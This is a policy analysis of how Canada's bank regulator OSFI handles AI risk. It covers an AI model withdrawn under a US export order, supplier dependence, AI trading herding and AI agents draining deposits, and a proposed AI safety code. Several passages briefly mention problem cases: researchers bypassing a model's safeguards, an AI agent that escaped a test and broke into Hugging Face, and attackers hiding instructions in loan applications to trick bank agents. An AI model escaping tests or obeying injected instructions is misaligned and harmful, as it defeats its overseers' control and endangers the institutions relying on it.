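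Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute that Friday evening and lost access at 9:59 p.m., so customers had less than five hours' warning. People using Anthropic's own apps could start a new session with an older model, but software that companies had connected to Fable 5 received only error messages until someone switched it to another model, according to 9to5Mac. The errors would matter more to a bank because they would stop automated processes, while an employee using an app could restart the conversation.

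The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1, more than 18 days after the shutdown.

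American users lost access to the models too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. With a working nationality check, a bank in New York could have kept Fable 5 while its competitor in Toronto lost it. US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on June 30 Anthropic was still arranging access for partners abroad. Running the models in a Canadian data centre would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign users wherever the computers were.

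As with Mythos Preview, there is no public evidence that a Canadian bank relied on either model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for a bank to test it properly and build it into a critical operation. For most banks, the worst direct effect was probably an interrupted trial. Anthropic's other models kept working. An order covering those could have done much more damage, because customers had had months to build them into their systems.

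Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney, who was governor of the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis, also compared the withdrawal to that crisis (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The comparison is fair in one respect, since in both cases many organizations depended on the same thing without a ready alternative. But the withdrawal is not known to have harmed any major banks, and the 2008 crisis brought several down.

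Switching to another American company might not have been enough. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A bank with two American suppliers can still depend on the US government for access to both.

### Applying B-10 to an AI supplier

Like E-23, B-10 requires less for low-risk uses, which may not need an exit plan. If a bank uses a model to read the accounts of every business that applies for a loan, it should probably treat the arrangement as high-risk and meet all of B-10's expectations.

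Before signing with an AI or cloud supplier, a bank should examine the supplier's finances, security, subcontractors and ability to work through a disruption. For a foreign supplier, it should also consider political and legal risks that could stop the service, such as an export ban, though it has little basis for estimating how likely a ban is. The law firm BLG (2025) warned that many AI suppliers may not yet be able to provide the validation and reporting that OSFI's rules on models require.

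**Contract terms.** OSFI lists 14 subjects that high-risk contracts should cover, including security, prompt notice of incidents, continuity plans and the return of data when the contract ends. The bank and OSFI should also have the right to evaluate the supplier's risk management or send in auditors. But even Canada's largest institutions may have little influence over the biggest suppliers' terms, according to the FIFAI report. B-10 allows a bank to accept a standard contract it can't negotiate, as long as it manages the risk in other ways, such as with backup systems.

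At most, a better contract could have entitled the bank to a refund in June. A supplier that gets only a few hours' notice cannot give its customers the 90 days a contract promises, and no contract can oblige a company to break the law.

A bank might buy a fraud detector, a customer service chatbot and a document reader from three different companies. If all three companies rent the same model from one AI developer, the bank loses all three products at once when that model becomes unavailable. Under B-10, the bank should find out about subcontractors like this developer before it signs a contract. It can then ask for notice of any change, the right to refuse a subcontractor, or an audit.

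Several firms told OSFI that these expectations would be hard to impose on their suppliers' suppliers. OSFI replied that institutions should scale their efforts to the risk and importance of each arrangement. For AI, a bank could start by asking every supplier which models its product uses and what would happen if the supplier lost access to them.

A bank's exit plan for an AI or cloud supplier should state what would trigger it, how the bank would keep critical operations running, and which alternatives it has, with their costs and timelines. Replacing one AI model with another is harder than it looks because the two can give different answers to the same instructions.

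Suppose the bank's usual model misreads 10 of 1,000 test tax returns and its replacement misreads 12. The replacement's errors could do much more harm, even though the counts are close. The usual model's mistakes might be mostly on blurred scans, which it marks as uncertain, while the replacement reads some losses as profits with high confidence. The bank would then approve loans to businesses that are losing money. To catch this, the bank has to study the errors as well as count them, and then test how they affect its loan decisions.

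If that work takes four weeks, the bank would still have been testing the replacement when Fable 5 came back. A substitute is useful in an emergency only if the bank has already tested it and kept those tests up to date. Otherwise, the bank needs employees who can do the work by hand.

Banks may need to retest a model even when a supplier restores it. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A bank that used Fable 5 to check its software would have got back a somewhat different product.

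### What it costs to depend less

The remedies protect against different failures, so a bank that prepares only for the last one may be unready for the next.

| Remedy | Would it help in an outage like CrowdStrike's? | Would it help in a withdrawal like June's? |
|---|---|---|
| A second cloud supplier | Only if the bank does not run the same faulty software on both | Not if both offer the same withdrawn model |
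| A second US model developer | No, if the bank's own computers crash | Yes, unless the US government restricts both |
| A downloaded model on the bank's own computers | Not if those computers run the faulty software | Yes, because the supplier cannot switch it off |
| Trained staff who can take over | Only if they have working computers or paper procedures | Yes, as long as they can keep up with the work |

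A second model costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a large bank spends $400,000 a year to keep one tested and ready, and losing its main model would cost $100,000 a day in overtime and delayed loans. An 18-day withdrawal would cost $1.8 million, so the second model is worth paying for if the bank expects such a withdrawal more than about once every four and a half years. A small lender that would lose only $10,000 a day would lose $180,000 in the same withdrawal. The second model would be worth the same expense only if the lender expected more than two such withdrawals a year, so the lender should probably rely on its staff instead.

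Some banks can afford to go further. RBC has its own AI computing centre in Ontario, which its AI chief, Bruce Ross, called the largest outside the federal government (Chouiekh, 2026, *RBC’s new AI chief says data will set winners apart*). Canadian companies are also building alternatives that other institutions could rent. Bell and Telus offer AI computing in Canada, and the Toronto company Cohere develops language models that customers can run on their own premises. The federal government's June AI strategy includes $700 million to provide smaller firms with affordable computing.

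RBC, a partner and customer of Cohere, warned that domestic systems could cost more and make companies less competitive technologically. These systems also still depend on American companies and hardware. CoreWeave, an American company, operates the Ontario data centre where Cohere is the main tenant, and Bell's system uses Nvidia chips. However, a bank that already has the chips can keep using them if new deliveries stop.

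Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico restricts Ottawa's ability to require companies to keep their computing in Canada. RBC notes that the agreement makes exceptions for measures that protect financial stability, so OSFI may have more freedom than other regulators to impose such a requirement. But the US government has already listed Canada's domestic computing plans as a trade barrier.

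Institutions also have a good reason to stay with the large suppliers. A cloud company can spread the cost of security specialists over thousands of customers, while a small insurer may have only a few people to protect its servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also Glasswing partners. This doesn't prove that large suppliers have fewer serious failures, but a small institution that moves its systems in-house to gain independence could easily end up less secure.

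A choice that is best for each institution may still be bad for the financial system. For example, 20 insurers might run their own servers, with each insurer's servers failing four days a year, at different times. If they all move to one cloud supplier that fails one day a year, each insurer gains three days of service, but none of the 20 can process a claim on the day the supplier fails. Because the move benefits each insurer, only a regulator has much reason to worry about them all failing at once.

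At an October 2025 workshop that OSFI co-hosted, participants could choose up to two measures that would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks. New legislation on AI suppliers was chosen by 52%, common testing and certification by 44%, more disclosure by 33%, and shifting AI models to alternative suppliers by 27%. Participants generally thought institutions should choose their own suppliers, and that requiring them to diversify was impractical because there were few suppliers and switching was difficult. Legislation could give a Canadian regulator direct authority over companies that OSFI now reaches only through their customers, although it would not stop a foreign government from ordering those companies to withdraw their services. Certification would probably help small lenders most, because they could rely on one thorough examination of a supplier that would not agree to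 an audit by each of them.

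## How AI could unsettle the financial system

Many AI models might react to the same news in the same way, which could harm the financial system even if every model works as intended and no supplier fails. OSFI and its partners held a workshop on such dangers on October 29, 2025. Participants worried that similar trading systems would sell at the same time, that AI agents would quickly move deposits out of banks, and that people who lost their jobs to AI would default on their loans.

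### The FIFAI workshops

The October workshop was part of the second round of FIFAI, the forum on AI that OSFI and the Global Risk Institute launched in 2022. The first round dealt with institutions' own use of AI. In the second, the organizers held four workshops between May and November 2025, on security, financial crime, financial stability and consumer protection. OSFI says more than 170 people took part.

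The Bank of Canada and the Department of Finance co-hosted the session on financial stability. More than 50 people from financial companies, federal and provincial regulators, universities and other businesses attended. They discussed how AI could amplify risks and what might reduce them, and voted in several polls. Most agreed that AI could make the system less stable unless institutions and governments took precautions.

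One poll asked experts what contributed most to systemic risk from AI and let them choose two answers. OSFI reported that 44% chose autonomous AI influencing markets, 32% supplier concentration, 30% AI systems that depend on and react to each other, 28% AI-driven shocks to the economy, and 22% reliance on AI with no human involved. If 50 people voted, only six votes separated the top two answers, so a slightly different group might have ranked them differently. The percentages measure these experts' opinions, not how likely a crisis is or how much it would cost.

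### Trading systems that sell together

Suppose 20 funds use AI trading systems trained on similar data, and news breaks that a large company has lost a major customer. If some systems sell the company's shares and others buy, the price falls a little. If all 20 sell within seconds, they find few buyers, and the price falls much further. That drop may trigger the automatic sales that some funds use to limit their losses. Indebted funds may then have to sell other assets too, which spreads the fall to companies unrelated to the news.

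Trading systems based on machine learning already account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to the European Central Bank research bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). But that figure covers many kinds of systems, and it doesn't show how many would react in the same way.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a short formula to explain why similarity matters. If each trader's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, then the variance of the average error of N traders is:

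(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. With 100 traders and no correlation, the group's typical error is a tenth of a single trader's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 71% of a single trader's, which is about seven times as large as with no correlation.

To measure how similarly AI models trade, researchers gave seven large language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They compared the part of each model's trading that was not a response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. More capable models behaved more alike, and averaging any number of models could remove only about half of the variance. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, although the test had only 21 pairs. If the same is true of real trading systems, a fund can't count on a second AI supplier for an independent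 opinion.

Similar behaviour can also steady prices. In a simulated market for one share, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced random traders with language models. The models traded towards the share's true value, so the price stayed closer to it as their number grew. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) likewise reports that AI traders usually kept prices near true value and produced weaker bubbles than human traders typically do.

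The benefit disappeared when every model received the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the share's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline, and one model traded in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. Real news is rarely so uniform, but a convincing deepfake of a bank's chief executive admitting to huge losses might briefly have a similar effect.

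The type of AI also matters. For the ECB bulletin, researchers had AI investors decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund that could fail if too many others withdrew. Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error as many trading systems do, all withdrew even when economic conditions were good. During training, staying invested had sometimes left them with nothing, while withdrawing always paid a little. Language models never withdrew in good conditions. In middling conditions, they split unpredictably because they made different predictions about what the others would do.

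A sell-off would threaten banks only if similar systems controlled a large share of trading, received the same misleading signal and sold faster than other investors could buy. Heavily indebted funds would probably have to be among the sellers, since a brief fall does little lasting harm to investors who can wait. Nobody knows how close markets are to meeting these conditions. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of them affect markets.

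Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall, would give people time to check whether the news was true. Some workshop participants thought existing controls already made herding less likely, and OSFI noted that Canadian institutions have developed their own trading models. Participants also worried about unregulated firms, which may use complex AI without the same safeguards.

Two Federal Reserve economists doubt that controls of this kind are enough. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that when many agents share one model, adding more agents can't dilute the risk from that model, and that monitoring can't prevent harm that is irreversible once an agent acts. They would limit agents' dependence on shared models in advance. Their numbers are only illustrative, and their argument applies better to a bank failure than to a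 fall in share prices, which can reverse within hours.

### AI agents that move deposits

McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes how an AI agent could watch a customer's balance, move idle cash into whichever account pays the most interest, and move it back in time for the next bill. The customer would earn more, but the bank would lose some of its cheapest funding and have to pay more for deposits or borrow elsewhere.

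AI agents could move household cash from accounts paying 0.1% interest to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. Three US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo) hold about US$1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026).

But most individual customers would gain little. CeFPro's *Bank Chiefs Dismiss AI Threat to Deposits* (2026) reports that the average customer in one US bank's low-cost deposit portfolio keeps about US$3,500 in a checking account. At the rates above, moving the full balance for a year would earn an extra US$112 to US$172, and the customer needs some of that balance for bills. Online banks have often paid higher rates than regional banks, yet their share of deposits has stayed at around 12% to 13%.

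The executives who gave these figures were speaking to investors and had reason to sound calm. S&P Global covered a survey of 402 US bank executives in which respondents called the growing use of AI for financial advice a threat to their deposit relationships. The steady share of online banks is also weak evidence about the effect of AI agents, because an agent would spare customers the effort of switching.

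Earlier technology made deposits less stable. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research on 4,000 US banks between 2010 and 2022, when many introduced mobile apps. The researchers found that customers came to move more money out of their deposits when the central bank raised interest rates. In China, users moved US$268 billion into Yu'e Bao, a money market fund, within about four years of its launch in 2013.

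But people with large balances may not be looking for interest. Argyle, Iverson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dynamics of Retail Deposit Balances* that these depositors did not respond to changes in interest rates and used their accounts mainly as a reserve for later spending. An AI agent might persuade some of them to move the money, since it could return the cash when they needed it.

Losing cheap deposits over several years would reduce a bank's profits, but losing them in a few days could force it to close. Workshop participants worried that AI agents managing companies' cash might react to news, social media rumours or interest rate changes. A company can have far more in one account than a household, often well above the deposit insurance limit, so it has more reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

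*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) cites research finding that 22 US banks suffered run-like outflows when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, driven by a small number of large depositors. A few hundred corporate treasurers with AI agents might therefore be enough to cause a dangerous run, without millions of households using them too.

Rajan and Ruaño also simulated bank runs, using a language model to play the depositors. Across 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points, the risk that trouble at one bank would bring down another jumped once information spillover between the banks reached about 0.10 on the simulation's scale. Closer connections among a bank's own customers also made runs faster and more likely. Because the language model stood in for human depositors, the results are better evidence about rumours than about AI agents.

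An AI agent can decide within seconds to withdraw money, but the money moves only as fast as payment systems and the bank's transfer limits allow. OSFI warned in the final FIFAI report that agents could move company deposits "rapidly", but did not estimate how long this would take. Crosman (2026) reported on October 1, in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made agents unlikely to empty banks any time soon.

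Banks can also block agents from customer accounts. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can make transactions for consumers, and shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo soon fell by more than 3%. The largest US banks restricted agents' access in October, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). Restrictions work best if a bank sets them before a run, because suddenly blocking agents during one would probably frighten its remaining customers.

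Serious harm would therefore require large depositors to let agents move money without approval, banks to accept those agents, and many agents to act on the same bad news. The ECB experiment is partly reassuring, since language models did not withdraw deposits when conditions were good. But their decisions were unpredictable in middling conditions, when a bank might survive if most depositors stayed.

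### A simplified liquidity example

A bank's liquidity coverage ratio is its liquid assets divided by the outflows it expects over 30 days. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits, expects customers to withdraw 5%, and holds $6 billion of liquid assets. Its ratio is $6 billion divided by $5 billion, or 120%. If AI agents instead move 15% of deposits out, the ratio is $6 billion divided by $15 billion, or 40%, and the bank needs another $9 billion to cover the withdrawals.

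If the bank can raise the money only by selling loans for 10% less than they are worth, it must sell $10 billion of loans and take a loss of $1 billion. News of that loss could lead to more withdrawals. To keep its ratio at 120% with a 15% outflow, it would have needed $18 billion of liquid assets, three times as much as it had. If those assets earned two percentage points less than loans, holding the extra $12 billion would cost $240 million a year.

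The example leaves out several things that would help the bank. The real ratio subtracts some of the money the bank expects to receive, such as loan repayments, and applies different outflow rates to different kinds of deposits. The bank could also offer higher interest or borrow from the central bank, but banks are reluctant to borrow that way because it can make them look weak. Travis Hill, who chairs the US deposit insurer, called this stigma an unsolved problem and said Silicon Valley Bank had shown that banks can't always sell securities fast enough (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*).

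It also leaves out where the money goes. If the $15 billion moves to other Canadian banks, they have more cash and could lend some of it back to the bank that lost it, so the system as a whole is in much less danger than that bank.

A bank that can meet $5 billion of withdrawals over a month might not be able to meet them in one afternoon, even with a ratio of 120%. The 15% outflow is an assumption, and none of the research on agents shows that it is realistic. The International Monetary Fund's 2025 stress tests found Canadian banks generally resilient to severe liquidity shocks, according to Torys' *IMF publishes 2025 Financial System Stability Assessment for Canada* (2025).

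OSFI revised its liquidity rules for certain retail deposits in May 2026, and it could require banks to assume larger outflows from accounts that AI agents control. To apply such a rule, banks would first have to identify those accounts. The ECB bulletin similarly suggests that institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI.

### Job losses and loan defaults

When a company replaces workers with AI, some of those workers may live on savings for a few months and then miss a mortgage payment. If this happens to many people in the same city, forced sales push down house prices, and lenders lose more on each default. Lenders can also lose money on loans to businesses that AI makes obsolete.

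Some workshop participants thought this was the main way AI could cause a systemic shock. In the final report, OSFI cites a 2024 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that AI will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and research by Citi that 54% of finance jobs could face displacement. In Canada, 54% would be about 460,000 of the financial sector's almost 850,000 jobs. Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, because AI can change a job without eliminating it, and people who lose their jobs may find others.

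The damage to lenders depends on how many people lose their jobs and how long they are out of work. A lender with 100,000 mortgages of $300,000 each would lose $30 million, or 0.1% of its mortgages, if 2% of borrowers lost their jobs, a quarter of those defaulted, and the lender lost 20% of each defaulted loan. It would lose $450 million, or 1.5%, if 10% lost their jobs, half of those defaulted because they couldn't find similar work, and falling house prices raised the loss on each defaulted loan to 30%. That exceeds the loss rate of slightly more than 1% that the large banks withstood in the Bank of Canada's stress test.

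Lenders can lose money from AI even if borrowers' average income doesn't fall. Suppose two borrowers earn the same amount, then one's income doubles and the other's disappears. Their average income is unchanged, but the richer borrower still pays only the agreed interest, while the other may default. Workshop participants described this kind of economy, in which some people and companies flourish while others decline, as "K-shaped".

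The worst outcome would require fast job losses among people with large mortgages, and few new jobs for them to take. Slow adoption, severance pay and a partner's income would reduce the harm. Lenders would also have more warning than in a bank run, since unemployment and missed payments would rise over months. Participants wanted government and industry to share data linking job losses to credit risk, and lenders to include AI-driven disruption in their stress tests.

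### The AGILE framework

The final FIFAI report, which OSFI dates to March 23, 2026, turned the workshops' advice into a framework called AGILE. AGILE builds on FIFAI's earlier EDGE principles (explainability, data, governance and ethics). The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Element | Main suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Teach boards about AI; watch for market and job disruption; add AI scenarios to stress tests | A lender estimates its losses if a tenth of its borrowers in office jobs are laid off |
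| Guardrails | Improve basic controls and data quality; keep people involved in high-impact decisions; examine suppliers closely | A trader must approve any AI order above a set size |
| Innovation | Invest in AI talent and modern systems; use AI to compete and to fight fraud | A bank tries out a new fraud detector in a test environment |
| Learning | Train staff, managers and consumers | Call centre staff practise spotting cloned voices |
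| Ecosystem resiliency | Set common standards for critical suppliers; share threat information; clarify rules and responsibilities in a crisis | Banks warn each other within minutes about a fake video |

AGILE isn't binding. It is most specific about trading, where it suggests circuit breakers, "kill switches" that shut down a faulty system, trading models built in-house, and stress tests that assume buyers have disappeared. The report treats clearer rules and better training for boards as immediate priorities, but leaves AI-driven economic stress tests for the "short to medium term".

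The framework offers less protection against agents that move deposits. It advises institutions to decide when their own agents need human approval, but a bank can't set those rules for an agent that a customer gets from a technology company.

Participants at the October workshop also suggested that an AI agent supervising another should use a different underlying model. This would help against a fault in one model, but may help less against shared errors of judgment, given the similarities that Ross and colleagues found between models from different companies.

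The Global Risk Institute's *Strategic Actions for AI-Enabled Financial System Resilience* later turned AGILE into more concrete proposals, such as designating critical AI providers as essential financial infrastructure.

### The risk of moving too slowly

Several participants thought the greatest long-term risk might be failing to innovate quickly enough, according to OSFI. Superintendent Peter Routledge challenged institutions at the workshop to consider whether they were "hiding behind incrementalism" while waiting for a regulator to act.

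The case for this view rests on financial stability as well as commercial interest. Criminals will use AI whether or not banks do, and a bank that steadily loses customers to better-equipped competitors will have lower earnings to absorb losses. JPMorgan, for example, is testing Smart Cash, which uses AI to move customers' money between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products. The bank may lose some cheap deposits as a result, but customers who use the tool have less reason to give an outside agent access to their money.

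Banks that hurry to adopt AI may underestimate the risk that many similar systems will sell or withdraw at the same time, because other institutions would bear some of the losses. The case for adopting AI quickly is strongest for uses such as fraud detection, where a mistake usually just delays a payment, and weakest for agents that can trade or move large sums without approval.

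## The proposed AI safety code

On October 7, 2026, the day before OSFI published the October outlook, Superintendent Peter Routledge said that OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions. Chouiekh reported his remarks from a Global Risk Institute summit in Toronto. The code would set minimum standards for how banks use AI. Until then, OSFI had taken a largely hands-off approach. OSFI had no draft or approved timeline, but Routledge said a consultation could begin as early as spring 2027.

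Routledge attributed the change to rapid advances in AI. He pointed to Claude Mythos and other frontier models that criminals could use for cyberattacks, and to AI agents that work with very little human oversight. "That's frightening," he told reporters.

He also thought Canadian banks were generally prepared for AI risks, but some were further ahead than others. OSFI wants a "minimum level of safety or resilience" so that weaknesses at one institution are less likely to spread to the firms it trades with, borrows from or lends to.

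A bank acting on its own has too little reason to prevent that kind of harm. Suppose a small bank could spend $3 million a year on controls that would save it $2 million a year in expected losses and save other institutions $4 million. The controls would be worth twice their cost, but buying them would leave the bank $1 million a year worse off. A minimum standard would require the bank and its federally regulated competitors to buy them. OSFI could not impose the code on provincial credit unions or technology companies, so some of them would still have weak controls.

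### How OSFI's position changed

According to Urosevic's *OSFI not thinking of touching AI regulation for now*, Routledge thought in late 2025 that regulating AI would probably be "acting too early" and could do more harm than good. He accepted that not regulating might let unintended concentrations of risk build up. He said that boards and executives had to work out how to use AI and that OSFI did not want to interfere. In OSFI's *Superintendent Routledge participates in a fireside chat at Reuters Future of Insurance*, he also urged institutions to be "bold" in adopting AI, particularly against fraud and cyberattacks, because he thought most of the risk came from outside the institutions.

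Routledge held to this position well into 2026. On April 28, he said OSFI was "avoiding premature regulation", according to OSFI's *Peter Routledge participates in a fireside chat at VersaFi & PwC*. OSFI kept to existing guidelines in its Mythos email the next day. In July, it still called its approach "technology-neutral", Retail Banker International reported.

OSFI therefore changed its public position in less than three months. During that time, people learned that an AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the incident influenced Routledge.

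OSFI has published little about the code since. Routledge was due to discuss AI in finance at the Tech Festival in Toronto on October 27, according to a media advisory from OSFI (2026), but there seems to be no published account of his remarks. On December 8, he is due to speak at the C.D. Howe Institute, a policy research organization, and take questions from reporters. The advisory for that event, from OSFI (2026), lists his topic as OSFI's evolving approach to risk and does not mention AI.

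### What a code could add

Routledge said the code would go beyond OSFI's earlier AI advisories. It would probably build on the FIFAI workshops and on OSFI's work with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The board outlined a framework for AI governance in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

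Most obviously, a code could turn OSFI's advice into requirements. OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin* states that the bulletins "are not regulatory expectations". In its July bulletin, for example, OSFI warned that when AI systems share credentials, a bank may be unable to tell which one took an action. A supervisor who finds three agents using one password today has to argue that this falls short of the general principles in guideline B-13, and the bank can reply that its other controls make up for it. If a code required a separate identity for every agent, the bank would have much less to dispute.

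OSFI has not said what the code would require. The last column of the table is inference from gaps in the current documents.

| Subject | What OSFI has now | What a code might require |
|---|---|---|
| Access for AI agents | A suggestion to give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions | A separate identity for every agent that can change records or move money |
| Human approval | A suggestion to require approval for high-impact actions | A list of actions that no agent may take alone |
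| Software flaws | An expectation to patch promptly, within timelines the institution sets | A maximum time for the most dangerous flaws |
| Loss of an AI system | A suggestion to keep manual fallbacks | A yearly test of running critical operations without AI |
| Suppliers' use of AI | A suggestion to make suppliers disclose it | A disclosure clause in every high-risk contract |

Fixed limits are easier to check than principles, but OSFI could easily set them wrong. A seven-day limit for patches would be too long for a flaw that criminals can exploit in one day, and it might be too short for an old payment system that needs two weeks of testing. A bank that now patches in four days might take seven once it knows that seven is acceptable. OSFI could avoid some of these problems by requiring each institution to set its own limit and show that it is short enough, though B-13 already comes close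 to requiring this.

The code's legal status is also unsettled. If OSFI issued it as a guideline, supervisors could enforce it through their ratings, as they do with existing guidelines.

### Whether the existing guidelines are enough

Until this fall, OSFI was the main defender of relying on technology-neutral guidelines. The argument for them is that harm depends on what a system does, not which technology it uses. An ordinary payment program with a faulty instruction can send $2 million to the wrong account just as an AI agent can. A rule that covered only AI would miss the ordinary program, and banks would spend time arguing about which systems count as AI.

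General guidelines also stay useful for longer. OSFI wrote B-13 in 2022, before banks had AI agents, but can still use it to demand faster patching. In the spring of 2026, Routledge told a credit union forum that boards should apply accountability, testing and controls to AI as they would to "any other material model or technology", according to OSFI's *Peter Routledge participates in a fireside chat at CCUA Regulatory Virtual Forum*.

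But at the April 28 event, he had also given a reason to treat AI differently, which was that it changes how institutions make decisions and who is accountable for them, because it becomes less clear where a decision came from. Suppose a bank's lending department uses an AI agent that a supplier built on another company's model and the bank's technology department installed. If the agent approves 500 bad loans, the two departments and the two companies can all blame one another. Under the existing guidelines, the bank should assign responsibility but can decide how.

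OSFI may settle part of this without an AI code. Until October 31, it consulted on a separate accountability regime for senior leaders, which it describes as based on principles and outcomes instead of detailed rules. If a bank had to name one executive responsible for the lending agent's decisions, a special rule about AI would be less necessary.

OSFI also has some reason to wait. Guideline E-23 takes effect only in May 2027, so OSFI could be consulting on new standards before it has seen how well E-23 works. The case for a code is therefore strongest on matters that existing guidelines cover least, such as which actions an AI agent may take without approval, and weaker on patching and suppliers, where supervisors can already demand a lot.

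### Competition and Routledge's November remarks

Others think OSFI's rules already burden banks too much. In an October 2025 speech (*Peter Routledge, Superintendent of Financial Institutions, delivered remarks*), Routledge said institutions had complained that regulators' conservatism slows them down needlessly and had asked for looser non-financial standards. An AI code would add another non-financial standard.

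Routledge has some sympathy with them. After the speech, he told reporters he was willing to be "a little bit less conservative" to increase competition, even though eight in ten innovators would probably fail (Bloomberg Law's *Canada Bank Watchdog Hints at Fixes to Boost Business Loans* (2025)). In June 2026, he told a Senate committee that OSFI wanted to avoid the "stability of the graveyard", in which a docile financial system holds back growth (OSFI's *Opening remarks to the Standing Senate Committee on Banking* (2026)). By then, OSFI had removed more than 600 pages of guidance, counting both English and French versions.

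He went further on November 2, less than four weeks after announcing the idea of a code, when he told a summit held by the news outlet The Logic that if regulation focused entirely on stability, "the industry itself will stop innovating". McIntyre reported that OSFI was raising its tolerance for risk to encourage "creative destruction", in which new companies challenge established ones and some of them fail. Routledge said the system could handle bank failures as long as they were rare and contained. After seeing how little the American bank failures of 2023 affected Canada, he had begun to wonder whether OSFI's requirements were too protective.

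These remarks can fit with a safety code because the two concern different kinds of failure. If a new online lender misjudges its customers and closes, its owners lose their money, deposit insurance covers most savers, and other banks take over the good loans. But if criminals use one flaw to break into ten banks in the same week, the failures are neither rare nor contained. OSFI could reasonably tolerate more failures like the lender's while doing more to prevent attacks that spread.

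OSFI can also add controls while easing capital requirements, because extra capital does little to prevent an attack. Routledge said in September that OSFI would consider easing those requirements for smaller lenders.

The conflict is over cost, especially for small institutions. If complying with the code cost every bank at least $1 million a year, that minimum would barely affect a bank earning $5 billion, but a new lender earning $10 million would lose at least a tenth of its profit. OSFI would be discouraging the new competitors it is trying to attract with easier capital rules and faster licensing. The large banks might welcome the code for that reason.

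OSFI could reduce the problem by tying the standards to what an institution's AI can do. A lender whose AI only summarizes documents would have to meet few requirements, while a lender of any size whose agents move money would have to meet them all. Routledge has acknowledged that proportionality is "easy to say and hard to implement", and that smaller institutions still have to meet the same core expectations on governance.

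A code might also help some institutions innovate by reducing the uncertainty about future rules that worried FIFAI participants. A bank that has delayed deploying an AI agent because it doesn't know what OSFI will accept may prefer a clear requirement to a vague principle. But the code would have to be short and stable enough to remove more uncertainty than it creates.

A narrow code covering weaknesses that could spread and AI agents with real authority would be consistent with what Routledge said in November, but detailed requirements for every chatbot would be hard to reconcile with it.

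### Timing and Canada's wider AI policy

E-23 will have taken nearly three and a half years from first draft to taking effect. If OSFI published a draft code in April 2027 and the process took as long, the code would take effect around September 2030. By then, banks would probably be using very different AI systems, so a code that named particular products or techniques would be out of date before it applied. OSFI could move faster by giving institutions less time to prepare, but that would be hardest for small institutions.

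The code would be narrower than Canada's AI policy. Ottawa has a voluntary AI code of conduct, which OSFI and FCAC acknowledged in 2024 as relevant to finance. In September 2025 it also launched an AI strategy task force, and lawyers expected the task force's advice to inform federal AI legislation, according to BLG's *OSFI responds to the growing use of AI* (2025). The government's June 2026 AI strategy includes money for computing. OSFI can issue a guideline under its existing powers without waiting for Parliament to pass a general AI law. But the guideline would apply only to the institutions OSFI regulates, and a later law might require OSFI to revise it.

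### OSFI's need for AI specialists

Routledge said OSFI has enough staff overall but needs more specialists, and will prioritize hiring people who know AI and digital technology. Federal agencies are under pressure to cap headcount. The institutions OSFI regulates pay almost all of its costs, so a cap may be a greater obstacle than money. Under a strict cap, OSFI could hire an AI specialist only when someone else left.

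OSFI may need fairly few specialists. If it examined the AI at each of its roughly 400 institutions every three years, it would carry out about 133 examinations a year. A team of four that spent three weeks on each could complete about 16 a year, so OSFI would need about 33 specialists. That is less than 3% of its 1,300 employees, so Routledge's claim that OSFI has enough staff overall is plausible. Finding 33 people with the right skills would be harder, because banks want to hire them too.

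OSFI has also been learning about AI by using it. Routledge said in late 2025 that OSFI first blocked employees' access to public AI tools to protect confidential information. It then acquired models for internal use and began trying them on specific supervisory tasks. This experience should help supervisors recognize a model's mistakes, but it won't teach them to test whether a criminal could trick a bank's AI agent into sending money.

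OSFI also has to balance its work on AI against other demands. Shortly before Routledge spoke in October, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, downgraded its assessment of how Canada supervises financial institutions. Routledge defended OSFI's work, but the criticism adds to the pressure to spend more time on financial crime.

A well-written code could help OSFI make better use of its existing specialists. An ordinary supervisor could check whether every agent has its own identity and whether the bank has rehearsed working without AI. The specialists could then focus on harder questions, such as whether the bank's tests would catch an attacker who hides instructions in a loan application.

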